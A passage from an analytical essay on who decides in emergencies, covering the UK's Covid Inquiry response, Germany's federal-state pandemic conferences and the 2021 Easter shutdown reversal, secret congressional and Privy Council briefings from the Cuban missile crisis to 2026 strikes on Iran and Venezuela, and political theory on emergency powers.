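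The UK government had already made some of these changes. In April 2025 it updated the Amber Book, its guide to how central government manages crises, which now recommends two cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations. It also explains how to set up a taskforce. Officials have since drafted detailed plans for a pandemic, and they tested parts of the taskforce in a national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

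In its formal response of March 2026, the UK Government (2026) relied largely on this work. It promised to involve the minister for women and equalities in decisions about vulnerable groups, but left the choice of committees to the prime minister of the day. It set no point at which the full Cabinet must take part, although late consultation of ministers there was one of the Inquiry's main complaints. The Amber Book's two committees closely resemble Covid-S and Covid-O, which had not prevented late consultation in 2020.

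The government accepted Recommendation 11 in one sentence, saying that the prime minister would make appropriate arrangements. Its response fell furthest short on Recommendation 15. It agreed that expiry dates and duties to report can be useful, but said that the government of the time would decide on the right parliamentary procedure, depending on the emergency. Ministers in the next emergency would therefore still choose how soon Parliament could vote on their use of emergency powers. The government has promised to examine these powers again in a review, due by March 2027, of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergencies.

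## Germany's federal-state conferences on COVID-19

In Germany, restricting daily life during an epidemic was mainly the job of the 16 states. Angela Merkel, the chancellor, therefore could not impose a lockdown as Boris Johnson could in England once he and a few ministers had decided on one. Instead, she met the state premiers, usually by video, and tried to agree on rules that all of them would adopt. In the first year of the pandemic, this conference settled most of Germany's main restrictions, although the constitution does not mention it and its resolutions had no legal force.

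### From resolution to ordinance

Before each meeting, senior officials in Berlin and the state capitals prepared a draft resolution. The premiers discussed it in two party camps, one around the Social Democrats (SPD) and the other around Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies (CSU), and then joined Merkel. Once they had agreed, each state government turned the resolution into an ordinance, which the federal Infection Protection Act allowed it to do without a vote in the state parliament. Local health offices, schools and police then had to apply the new rules. Sören Link, the mayor of Duisburg, recalled that instructions for schools often arrived by email on a Friday afternoon or evening and took effect on Monday.

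Link was speaking to a commission that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, set up in 2025 to study the pandemic. The transcript of that hearing, *Wortprotokoll der 16. Sitzung* (2026), also includes an account by Bodo Ramelow, the former premier of Thuringia. He said he set out for the first pandemic conference, on 12 March 2020, determined not to close any schools. Scientists presented a model of how infections might grow, and he changed his mind during the longest discussion of the day. His cabinet approved the decision by telephone the next morning.

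The resolution of 12 March listed school closures only as an option for places with growing outbreaks. But the next morning Bavaria announced that it would close its schools, and according to a book by Jens Spahn, then the federal health minister, all the other states followed within hours.

### The night of 22 March 2021

A year later Germany was in a third wave, and the premiers were less willing to act together. On 3 March 2021 they had agreed on an "emergency brake", under which districts would bring back restrictions if they recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Some states were slow to apply it. A federal election was due in September, and Armin Laschet, one of the premiers, hoped to succeed Merkel.

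*Merkel's last stand* (Rinke and Carrel, 2021), a Reuters report, reconstructs the next meeting. Fourteen premiers attended by video on Monday 22 March. After hours of deadlock over curfews and holidays, Merkel called a 15-minute break shortly after six in the evening, but it lasted six hours. Conservative and SPD premiers talked separately, and Merkel asked her chief of staff, Helge Braun, for other ideas. Braun, a doctor with intensive care experience, proposed a five-day shutdown over Easter. Most shops would be closed on Good Friday, Easter Sunday and Easter Monday anyway, so the plan added only the Thursday and the Saturday. The premiers accepted it, and the meeting ended at 2:30 in the morning.

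Ramelow belonged to the Left party, which was in neither of the main camps. He told the Bundestag commission that he had spent six hours in front of an empty screen because the others had forgotten that three premiers were still connected. He also said this was the origin of his famous admission that he played Candy Crush during conferences, which cannot be right because he had made the admission in January. But Rinke and Carrel, writing ten days after the meeting, also report that he was left waiting. He and Reiner Haseloff, the premier of a neighbouring state, passed the time looking through video backgrounds.

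Merkel then told reporters that 1 and 3 April would be "days of rest". Her statement, in the Bundesregierung's *Meeting between Federal Chancellor Merkel and the Heads of Government* (2021), shows that the leaders had not yet seen a legal text. The federal government still had to propose how to put the plan into law and how to justify it.

It was unclear what a "day of rest" meant legally. Employers would normally owe holiday pay if it counted as a public holiday, but different rules would apply if it was a closure under the Infection Protection Act. *Doch keine Osteruhetage*, in the pharmacy assistants' magazine PTA in Love, describes confusion over whether pharmacies could open. The Oman Observer's *After backlash, Merkel ditches stricter Easter lockdown* reports that businesses complained about another shutdown, while medical experts said the measures were too weak. At 10:45 a.m. on Tuesday,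 Alexander Dobrindt, a leading conservative MP, asked for changes. The interior minister, Horst Seehofer, then objected to the request that churches hold their Easter services online.

On Wednesday Merkel reconvened the premiers and told them she was dropping the shutdown. At 12:30 she announced this publicly, 34 hours after the earlier meeting had ended. "This mistake is mine alone," she said, and asked for forgiveness. The Bundesregierung's *Decision on “quiet days” over Easter reversed* explains that the government could not answer all the questions in time, including whether employers had to pay staff for the hours not worked. The rest of the agreement, including the emergency brake, remained in place.

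### Tired leaders and no legal text

Fatigue probably contributed to the mistake. The break lasted until about midnight, so the full group had at most two and a half hours to examine the plan at the end of a very long day. But no one can separate the effect of fatigue from that of the deadlock, since both would have given the group a reason to accept the first agreement available.

The lack of legal checking is a better explanation, because the plan failed over legal and practical questions. An employment lawyer could have raised the problem of wages that night. Oliver Schenk, who had run the state chancellery in Saxony, told the commission that officials already check resolutions before states put them into law, and that another formal procedure would only add bureaucracy. That is a fair point about ordinary resolutions, but at Easter the leaders announced the plan before officials could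 check it. The first day of rest was nine days away and, unlike the ministers in Dublin in 2008, the leaders did not have to decide before markets opened, so they could have slept, had a text drafted and met again the next evening.

The evidence about leaks is weaker. Ramelow complained that journalists were sometimes connected live to the conferences, and participants passed on Merkel's words from the hurried call on 24 March. Premiers who expect their remarks to leak have good reason to save their real views for a smaller group, which leaves the others looking at an empty screen. But neither Ramelow nor Reuters says that a leak shaped the Easter plan.

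Merkel took the blame alone, although 16 premiers had accepted the plan. MPs questioned her in the Bundestag the same day, and The Local's *Merkel admits Easter coronavirus shutdown plan her 'mistake alone'* (2021) reports that some in the opposition called for a confidence vote, which she declined to seek. No parliament could call all 17 leaders to account for their joint decision. The Bundestag could remove Merkel but had no power over the premiers, and each state parliament could question only its own premier. Someone close to Merkel told Reuters that her apology was also a way to go on the attack, because it drew attention to the premiers' part in the failure.

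### Did parliaments only hear the results?

German courts have long held that parliament itself must decide the essential questions when the state restricts basic rights. For most of 2020, the states relied largely on a general clause in the Infection Protection Act that allowed "necessary protective measures". Critics objected that the clause was too vague to support months of closures, and that the conference was making decisions that belonged to parliaments.

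Hans-Georg Maassen, a former head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, made this complaint most strongly in a written statement to the commission. He argued that informal bodies had made decisions that were binding in practice, and that the Bundestag and the state parliaments could often only approve them. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had nominated him as an expert, but people politically far from the AfD partly agree. Ramelow said that in the first months parliaments could neither contribute before a conference nor depart from its decisions afterwards. State governments informed the speakers and party leaders, but he did not consider this involvement.

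Schenk defended the conference by pointing out that everyone who took the decisions had been elected, and that a federal state needs somewhere for its governments to coordinate. When Lena Gumnior, a Green MP, asked where the conference as a body got its legitimacy, he repeated that its members were answerable at home. Michael Brenner, a constitutional lawyer, argued that the conference raised no constitutional problem because it could not make binding rules.

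Brenner's argument is legally sound but describes the practice poorly. The political scientist Nathalie Behnke told the commission that she and her colleagues had compared the conference's resolutions between March 2020 and March 2021 with the ordinances that followed. All 16 states had put almost 80% of the resolutions into law unchanged. Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria were consistently stricter than the agreement, while some states, mainly in the east, were laxer, especially about curfews. This is evidence that the conference coordinated well, as Behnke argued, but it also supports the critics, because a body whose decisions nearly always become law in every state is more than a forum for discussion.

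Parliaments are partly responsible. Sina Fontana, a law professor on the commission, said its members had the impression that parliaments had not been eager to use their chance to take part. Ramelow remembered that, early on, members of parliament were glad to be informed but did not want to discuss his worries in any depth.

### A list of measures

By autumn 2020, Ramelow was refusing to support further resolutions unless parliaments were involved. Merkel phoned him about his objections and raised the matter at the conference the next day. Courts were becoming uneasy too, and in October Bavaria's highest administrative court doubted whether the general clause could still justify such long and severe restrictions.

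On 18 November 2020 the Bundestag added section 28a to the Infection Protection Act. The section listed 17 kinds of measure that states could use against COVID-19 while the Bundestag's declaration of a national epidemic was in force, from masks and contact limits to the closure of restaurants and schools. States could ban religious gatherings or confine people to their homes only if other measures would not be enough. They had to publish reasons for their ordinances, which normally expired after four weeks unless renewed.

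Section 28a gave citizens and judges a list of measures to check an ordinance against. But most of those measures were already familiar, and restaurants had been shut since 2 November under an agreement reached at the conference. The conference continued to decide which of the measures allowed by the Bundestag the states would use, and when. The Easter shutdown, four months later, shows that the new section had done little to change how the leaders reached their agreements.

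In November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court held that the general clause had been a sufficient legal basis in the spring of 2020, which also weakens the claim that the earlier ordinances lacked one. The court upheld Saxony's limits on social contact but found Bavaria's ban on leaving home without a good reason disproportionate.

### The federal emergency brake

After Easter, Merkel stopped trying to persuade all 16 premiers. The next conference, planned for 12 April, did not take place, and on 13 April her cabinet approved a bill to write the emergency brake into federal law. The Bundestag passed it on 21 April by 342 votes to 250, with 64 abstentions. The next day the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, let it through. Haseloff, then its president, called this a low point for German federalism.

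The new section 28b applied automatically in any district with more than 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people for three days in a row. A household could meet only one other person, and most people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Schools had to stop teaching in person when the rate exceeded 165. These rules expired on 30 June.

| | Easter shutdown | State ordinances under section 28a | Federal emergency brake |
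|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The chancellor and 16 premiers | Each state government, usually after a conference | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat letting the bill pass |
| Legal text at the time of decision | None | Ordinance with published reasons | Statute with fixed thresholds |
| Speed | Withdrawn after 34 hours | Usually in force within days | In force ten days after cabinet approval |
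| Main court that could overturn it | None, as it never became law | The state's highest administrative court | Federal Constitutional Court |

The Bundestag took longer than a conference, but only ten days. Much of the month between the Easter meeting and the new law passed before MPs had a bill to consider. In the autumn, both chambers had approved section 28a in a single day. The extra time in April was useful because experts could comment on the draft at a public hearing, and MPs moved the start of the curfew from nine o'clock to ten and lowered the threshold for closing schools from 200 to 165. Reported infections peaked within days of the law taking effect, too soon for it to have been the main cause, so the peak is little evidence of how well the restrictions worked.

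The emergency brake was clearer than a resolution because the same thresholds applied everywhere and no state had to pass an ordinance first. It was also harder to challenge, because administrative courts could suspend a state ordinance but only the Constitutional Court could strike down a federal statute. That court received hundreds of complaints. It refused to suspend the curfew in May 2021 and gave its full rulings on 19 November, almost five months after the law had expired.

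The Constitutional Court upheld the curfews, the contact limits and the school closures. It accepted that these were serious restrictions but gave the legislature some latitude because the danger was great and the science was uncertain. In the ruling on schools, it recognised for the first time that children have a constitutional right to school education. It still found the closures lawful, partly because they were temporary and states had to offer distance teaching where possible.

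Critics thought the court was too deferential because it relied on written expert opinions and held no oral hearing. Some complainants also accused its president, Stephan Harbarth, of bias after he and other judges attended a dinner with Merkel's government in June 2021 that included a discussion of decisions under uncertainty. The court dismissed the accusation. The rulings are good evidence that the emergency brake was lawful, but they do not establish that each measure worked or was the best choice.

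It is harder to say whether people accepted the law more readily because parliament had passed it. Rinke and Carrel cite a poll of 5,002 people, taken around the end of March, in which two-thirds backed Merkel's approach and wanted her to intervene more strongly in the states. This suggests support for national rules, but the poll came before the emergency brake and did not test whether a vote in parliament mattered. In 2026, Brenner cited another survey in which two-thirds thought Germany had come through the pandemic fairly well, but that question is too broad to compare support for different procedures.

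### What the inquiries have heard

The commission has 14 MPs and 14 outside experts and must report by the end of June 2027, so its hearings have produced testimony and proposals but no final conclusions. One of the experts, Michael Müller, was mayor of Berlin in 2021 and helped present the Easter shutdown to the press. His experience is useful, but he is helping to judge decisions he took part in.

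Two former interior ministers told the commission in January 2026 that the federal government needed more power. According to dpa-AFX's *Ex-Minister schlagen Bundeskompetenz vor*, Thomas de Maizière of the CDU dismissed the conference's resolutions as "political arrangements" and said a government could not lead that way in a crisis. He wanted a federal disaster law, which would probably require a constitutional amendment. Nancy Faeser of the SPD asked why only the states could declare a disaster.

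Schenk opposed replacing the conference with a crisis staff, arguing that the public would never accept a lockdown ordered by officials. Link agreed that politicians must decide, but wanted matching crisis staffs at federal, state and local level to carry out the decisions and report problems back. These positions are compatible if the staff prepares and checks a plan and elected leaders approve it. Behnke defended the conference more generally, on the grounds that when nobody knows the best response, it is worth taking longer to bring together different knowledge and values. The Easter meeting does not support that argument well, since Braun's plan came out of a break in which much of the group had no part.

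Several states are holding their own inquiries, which have not agreed on a verdict either. ntv's *Corona-Krise* (2026) describes the interim findings of Brandenburg's commission, discussed in July 2026, as contested.

The federal commission's mandate requires it to judge every decision by what people knew at the time, as Euronews' *Enquete-Kommission* (2025) reports. That rule helps excuse the premiers who closed schools in March 2020, when they knew little about the virus. It does much less to excuse the Easter shutdown, because the leaders could have asked who would pay wages on a day of rest without knowing anything new about the virus.

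## Telling legislators and opposition leaders in secret

President Kennedy began telling the leaders of Congress about the missiles in Cuba at 5 p.m. on Monday 22 October 1962, two hours before his television broadcast. Congress was not in session, and government aircraft had brought several of them from their home states. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Fulbright, 1986* (1986), J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, recalled sharing a plane with Richard Russell and Carl Vinson, who chaired the armed services committees of the Senate and House. They guessed the summons was about Cuba, but nobody had told them. The Miller Center's *Meeting with the Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists 13 members of Congress from both parties.

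Kennedy said he had decided on a blockade and asked to hear any strong disagreement. The History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22* recounts the taped argument. Russell wanted an invasion as soon as the army could assemble one. He said that Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union often enough and that a delay would only lead to more American deaths. "We're either a first-class power or we're not," he added. Fulbright called a blockade the worst of the alternatives, because stopping a Russian ship would be an act of war against Russia, whereas invading Cuba, which was not in the Warsaw Pact, would not. He favoured "an invasion, and an all-out one, and as quickly as possible".

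Kennedy replied that the missiles might be fired at American cities during an invasion, and that the Soviets would probably seize Berlin. McNamara said about 8,000 Soviet military personnel were at the sites. Nobody in the room knew that some 40,000 were on the island, with short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against a landing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, CIA director John McCone's record of the meeting, it ended at 6:35 so that Kennedy could prepare to speak at seven.

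### Would an earlier briefing have led to an invasion?

Fulbright said in 1986 that Kennedy "wasn't really consulting them, he was telling them". Graham Allison and the historian Arthur Schlesinger took much the same view of Congress's part in the crisis. A tape from the next day supports this view. In the University of Virginia Press transcript, Kennedy's officials discuss whom else to brief, moving between members of Congress and the *New York Times* columnist James Reston. They evidently saw these briefings as a way to win support.

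Kennedy's own advisers had begun by favouring an air strike. This weakens the defence that Russell and Fulbright's advice was dangerous and might have pushed him into an attack if he had heard it on Tuesday 16 October. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) reports his brother's remark that the congressional leaders had reacted much as the ExComm did when it first heard of the missiles. The memoir is unreliable and Robert Kennedy missed the meeting, but the tape of 16 October supports the comparison. The advisers then had six days to reconsider, while the senators had about an hour and a half. Fulbright later accepted that he had reacted immediately, and said that a legislator in that position depends on what he is told in the briefing.

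There is some evidence that a little more time might have led legislators to reconsider. McCone visited Russell, Vinson and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper on 23 October and wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 23* that Russell had moved to "reserved approval". None of the three thought the United States should have made a surprise attack. But Russell still wanted an invasion. He accepted the blockade as a step towards removing the missiles by force, partly because McCone had shown him that the president's speech allowed further action without another warning.

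Giving all the leaders a vote on the first day would therefore have been risky, but Kennedy could have brought in one or two of them on the Wednesday or Thursday. Fulbright was an obvious candidate, because he had written to Kennedy opposing the Bay of Pigs landing. He might have changed his mind about the missiles, as several advisers did, or strengthened the case for a strike. Kennedy would also have had to trust him with the secret for several days.

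Congress had some influence before the crisis began. *Congress, the Cuba Resolution and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hulme, 2021) argues that the White House hardly needed to ask what Congress thought, because members had been demanding strong action for weeks. In September the Senate voted 86–1 and the House 386–7 for a resolution to prevent a dangerous military build-up in Cuba "by whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms". *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hulme, 2023) shows that government lawyers treated the resolution as legal authority for the blockade and that Kennedy cited it in his speech.

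The resolution is good evidence against the common claim that Kennedy acted without any authority from Congress. But it was broad enough to cover an invasion as easily as a blockade, and it gave members no part in choosing between them.

### From notice to consent

Politicians use the word "consultation" for several very different things.

| What the leader does | What legislators can still change | Examples |
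|---|---|---|
| Gives notice after acting | Only what happens next | Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, 1980; the capture of Venezuela's president, January 2026 |
| Gives notice before acting, with the decision made | Very little, unless their objections alarm the leader | The missile crisis briefing, 1962; air strikes on Libya, 2011 |
| Gives them a chance to object while the decision is open | The decision, if they can persuade the leader | The "Gang of Eight" procedure for covert action, when it works as Congress intended |
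| Must obtain their consent | The decision itself, by voting against it | The American bank rescue bill, 2008; German military deployments abroad |

The 1962 meeting almost gave legislators a chance to object, because Kennedy asked for their opinions and argued with the answers. But his broadcast was less than two hours away, so he was very unlikely to change course.

American law is vague about whether a president must consult Congress before using force or only inform it. Michigan Public's *Why Congress rarely pushes back when presidents deploy military force* (2026) explains that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires consultation beforehand "in every possible instance" and a report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The deadline for the report is clear, but a president can easily claim that a short call to a few leaders was consultation. In March 2011 Barack Obama's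 White House briefed leaders of both parties the day before the first air strikes on Libya. The Wilson Center's *Congress' War Dance Is Often a Salsa Sidestep* reports that members complained the intervention was already "a done deal".

### The Gang of Eight

A covert action is an operation abroad in which the American government means to hide its own role. The president must normally approve one in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees of both houses before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* allows him to tell only eight people:

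- the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee
- the speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate

Congress created this procedure in 1980, after Carter kept the Iran rescue attempt from the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reports that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group so that at least somebody responsible for oversight would know. From the start, Congress also hoped to "share the President's burden on difficult decisions".

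A president who uses the procedure must give the eight his reasons in writing. He must also tell the other committee members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days he must either show them the finding or explain to the eight why it must stay restricted. He can renew the restriction every 180 days by giving the eight a new explanation. If he does not notify even the eight beforehand, he must later inform both committees in full, "in a timely fashion", and say why he waited.

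The eight can object to an operation but cannot veto it. They can try to persuade their colleagues not to refill the CIA's contingency fund, but they would probably have to reveal something about the operation to do so. Critics complain that the eight cannot take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss what they learn with other committee members. The statute contains none of these bans. The Congressional Research Service found that they seem to have come from the executive branch, whereas the statute's sponsors in 1980 had expected the eight to decide when to tell their colleagues.

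The procedure also does not cover most open uses of force. As the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains, "traditional military activities" are exempt, and the armed services and appropriations committees oversee them under different rules. Presidents still often telephone the eight before an air strike by custom.

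### Privy Council terms

British prime ministers rely on an oath of secrecy when they brief opposition leaders "on Privy Council terms". The Privy Council is an ancient body of royal advisers whose members now include cabinet ministers and, normally, the leaders of the main opposition parties. They swear to keep its business secret and usually belong for life. No statute sets out when the government must offer such a briefing or what it must contain.

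During the Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher offered these briefings to opposition leaders. David Steel, the Liberal leader, and David Owen of the Social Democratic Party accepted. Michael Foot, the Labour leader, refused because he wanted to remain free to question the government. Both choices were reasonable, since the briefings gave Steel and Owen better information for judging the campaign, but they could not repeat what they had heard. Tam Dalyell's later questions about the *Belgrano* relied on public statements and a leak.

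On the evening of 11 January 2024, Rishi Sunak's government briefed Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, shortly before British aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Starmer supported the strikes. Sunak gained political cover and Starmer avoided being surprised, but other MPs could not question ministers until the following week.

### Leaders who could not deliver the votes

The bank rescues of 2008 tested whether legislative leaders could speak for their members. On the evening of 18 September, the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the Federal Reserve chairman, Ben Bernanke, met leaders of both parties in the office of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House. They warned that the financial system could collapse within days and asked for a law allowing the Treasury to buy bad assets from banks. The leaders came out shaken and promised to act quickly.

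Paulson could not spend the money without an act of Congress, so he was asking for consent. Two days later his department sent a three-page proposal that asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congressional negotiators added oversight and released the money in stages. The leaders of both parties in the House backed the new bill, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, a result that 12 members could have reversed by changing sides. Republicans voted against it by 133 to 65, and 95 Democrats joined them.

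Most members had not been in Pelosi's office, and they faced voters in five weeks. Many had heard from angry constituents who thought Congress was rewarding the people who had caused the crisis. Leaders could pass on Paulson and Bernanke's warning, but members had to decide whether to believe it. The stock market's fall of about 7% that day gave them evidence they could see for themselves. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, with higher deposit insurance and added tax breaks, and the House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171.

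The defeat delayed the law by four days during a panic, and nobody can say how much damage the delay did. But a majority in each house openly supported the final law after members had argued about it in public, which gave it much more authority than a promise from a dozen leaders could have.

### Iran and Venezuela, 2025–26

On 21 June 2025, American bombers struck three nuclear sites in Iran between about 6:40 and 7:05 p.m. Washington time. Donald Trump announced the strikes at 7:50. PolitiFact cites a CNN report that the White House had told the top Republicans in Congress beforehand but not the Democrats. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a member of the Gang of Eight, said he learned of the attack from social media.

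The administration's accounts conflicted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the administration had notified Congress after the aircraft were safely out of Iran. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that officials had called Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, before the strike but had been unable to reach Hakeem Jeffries, his counterpart in the House. Schumer's office described a perfunctory call without details. Schumer may therefore have had some notice, but nobody claimed that he had a chance to object.

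Raw Story notes that Trump sent Congress a letter after the strikes, as earlier presidents had done. The letter met the 48-hour rule but did not settle whether he should have asked Congress first. According to The Cipher Brief, the legal case for acting alone likely rests on the president's role as commander in chief, a long history of similar operations and a narrow reading of Congress's powers. The following week, the Senate rejected a resolution to restrain him.

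At 10:46 p.m. on 2 January 2026, Trump ordered the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and American helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 the next morning. Leaders in Congress learned of the operation only after it had begun. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the mission did not allow advance notice, and Trump said that Congress tended to leak. Surprise was essential to the operation. But the best-known leak of attack plans in the previous year had come from the administration's own Signal group, so it is hard to argue that telling eight legislators posed a unique risk.

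The White House gave more notice before the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 than it had the previous June. Leavitt said that Rubio had called the Gang of Eight beforehand and reached seven of them. This avoided a repeat of June's partisan complaint, but the larger dispute continued because notifying seven members of Congress does not authorize a war.

According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the House passed a concurrent resolution opposing the war on 3 June, and the Senate followed on 23 June. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president and has no legal force. On 24 June, after Trump had met Republican senators in private, a binding measure failed in the Senate when two members who had supported the first resolution withheld their votes. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, blames such failures on long silence in Congress and on judges who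 avoid these disputes. The June votes fit part of that argument, but by then Congress had spoken against the war and lacked the votes to pass a binding measure.

### Scrutiny or shared blame?

Secret briefings can change a decision. In 2004 the press reported that Pelosi, then minority leader, had objected strongly to a covert plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and that the White House had scaled the plan back. Successes like this seldom become public, so such briefings are probably more useful than the public record suggests.

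A legislator briefed in secret may be able to do little. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was told about a secret programme to intercept Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he could not evaluate or endorse the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. When newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005, President George W. Bush pointed out that he had briefed leaders in Congress more than a dozen times. Rockefeller then published his letter.

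Without that letter, the public would have had little reason to doubt that he had agreed. Pelosi had no such letter in 2009, when she and the CIA disagreed about whether its officers had told her in September 2002 that the agency had already waterboarded a prisoner.

On this evidence, confidential briefing mainly spreads responsibility, although it sometimes provides real scrutiny. Scrutiny is most likely when legislators are told before the leader has decided and can consult a cleared lawyer or specialist. They also need a dated record of what officials told them and how they replied. Cleared staff and a short written record would add little risk to most operations. Giving legislators enough time is harder, but Kennedy had six days in which to brief them and Blair had a year.

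An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987), written during an American naval operation in the Persian Gulf, proposed that the administration meet the same group of congressional leaders every week. Regular meetings would help with the problem Fulbright described, since leaders who already knew the background could question a briefing instead of just reacting to it. After months of meetings, however, they might start to think like the inner circle and find it harder to criticise decisions they had heard being made.

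## Whether a small group may decide for everyone

Legislators who hear about a decision in secret rarely have the power to stop it, so briefing them does not settle whether a few people may decide at all. Those few choose for millions who have not agreed to the choice and often don't know about it. Political theorists disagree about whether an emergency gives anyone the right to do this. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much harm delay does, which the cases can help establish.

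### The case for a few

A small group can meet within minutes and agree within an hour. When a danger is growing, the time saved may matter more than anything a longer discussion would add. A small group can also keep a secret, as Kennedy's did while he chose between a blockade and bombing. Voters also know whom to blame for its decisions, whereas they could hardly tell when 17 German leaders agreed on the Easter shutdown.

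The moral case for letting a small group decide depends on what people would want. Passengers on a ship taking on water would want the captain and the engineer to act at once, without polling everyone on board. If nearly all of them would have chosen that arrangement beforehand, the captain is arguably doing what they want even though nobody asked them.

If people would want someone to act for them in an emergency, that is a good reason to allow it, but it justifies less than leaders often claim. Passengers on a leaking ship would want a competent captain with no private stake in the choice, and they would want him to give up his extra powers once the leak had stopped. A leader who appeals to what the public would want has to meet the same conditions, and he is a poor judge of whether he does.

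### Do executives lead whatever the law says?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think it is "practically inevitable" that the executive will take charge of a serious crisis. Their paper *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the American responses to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They take the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party.

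Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators have little reason to prepare before a crisis, because no bloc has a strong incentive to push the matter up a crowded agenda. Once a crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and procedures to manage events that change by the hour, so officials act first, under whatever old laws they can find. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. The executive then asks for new powers and, by Posner and Vermeule's account, Congress grants most but not all of what it requests.

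In a passage that Law & Liberty quotes from their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that politics and public opinion "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse". They call the stronger fears of presidential power "tyrannophobia", according to the University of Chicago Magazine. George W. Bush claimed sweeping powers of his own after the 2001 attacks, but by 2008 he had lost much of his popularity and credibility, and his administration deferred to Congress.

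Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, replies with a scene from 25 September 2008. After a White House meeting broke up in disarray, Henry Paulson went down on one knee and begged Nancy Pelosi for congressional action. The Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, and only Congress could provide the money. Huq concludes that law and politics work together to restrain presidents. Posner, in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, later wrote that he and Vermeule had never claimed that presidents face no constraints from Congress or the courts. He added that he still prefers action if the alternative is gridlock.

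Someone in the executive nearly always moves first, as Posner and Vermeule argue, but the decision can be made by a full cabinet rather than a small inner circle. The Welsh cabinet made most of its COVID-19 decisions together. Legislatures can also act quickly, at least where the government has a majority. The German parliament approved its list of permitted restrictions in a single day. The political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on is weakest when a decision is secret. American voters could not influence Kennedy's choice of a blockade because they did not know about the missiles.

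### Thinking before the emergency

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry, who gave a lecture called *Thinking in an Emergency* (1994) and published a book of the same title in 2011, denies that people must choose between thinking and acting. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) explains that she regards habit as an unrecognised form of thinking. She told Johnson, an editor at *Boston Review*, that people can deliberate in advance and build the results into procedures and laws, which then let them act very quickly. Someone who has prepared may have to invent only one thing in ten on the spot, having already rehearsed the rest.

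One of her examples is the Kobe earthquake of 1995, when people from Japan's neighbourhood associations helped clear the rubble. They had not practised for an earthquake, but sweeping their own streets and looking after elderly neighbours had made them used to taking responsibility for the place where they lived. Another is Switzerland, where the law obliges people to build a fallout shelter at home or pay towards a public one. About 80% of voters in a 2003 referendum supported this requirement.

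These examples are convincing about rescue and shelter, where thousands of people can act separately. They are less helpful when a government must make one choice for everyone, as Churchill's war cabinet did in May 1940. Preparation can also fail, as it did at Fukushima, where the official plan relied on a local centre that lost power and communications. Even so, Scarry weakens the claim that there is no time to ask the public, because a government can ask years earlier. If a law already states what leaders may do and for how long, a small group can act quickly on authority that others have given it.

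Nomi Claire Lazar argues in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) that an emergency does not suspend ordinary moral rules. Governments always have to pursue both order and justice, in her view, and an emergency changes their relative weight without cancelling either. On this view, a government that confines people to their homes during an epidemic may be justified, but their liberty still counts, so the government should explain its reasons to them and confine them no longer than necessary.

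Jonathan White worries more about what happens when one emergency follows another. In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019), he examines how European Union leaders and officials handled the euro crisis and others, repeatedly departing from normal procedures and defending each departure as necessary. Exceptional measures can then become precedents, and voters find it hard to tell who is responsible. Frykholm describes an older warning by Clinton Rossiter, which Scarry draws on, that permanent emergency would make citizens hand ever more power to presidents and prime ministers.

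Vermeule similarly told Harvard Law School (2011) that executive power, like the stock market, goes up and down but rises in the long run. That may describe the past accurately, but it gives no reason to think each increase was needed. White's point also counts against judging emergencies one at a time, since each transfer of power may look reasonable even when the total does not.

### The Roman dictator and the rising majority

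One old remedy is to stop the people who declare an emergency from using the powers it creates. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, describes how the Roman Republic did this. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money, could not start an offensive war and had to leave within six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none overstayed.

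The rule held only while powerful men accepted it. Sulla revived the title of dictator in 82 BC, after more than a century of disuse, and took it with no time limit. Julius Caesar eventually held it for life.

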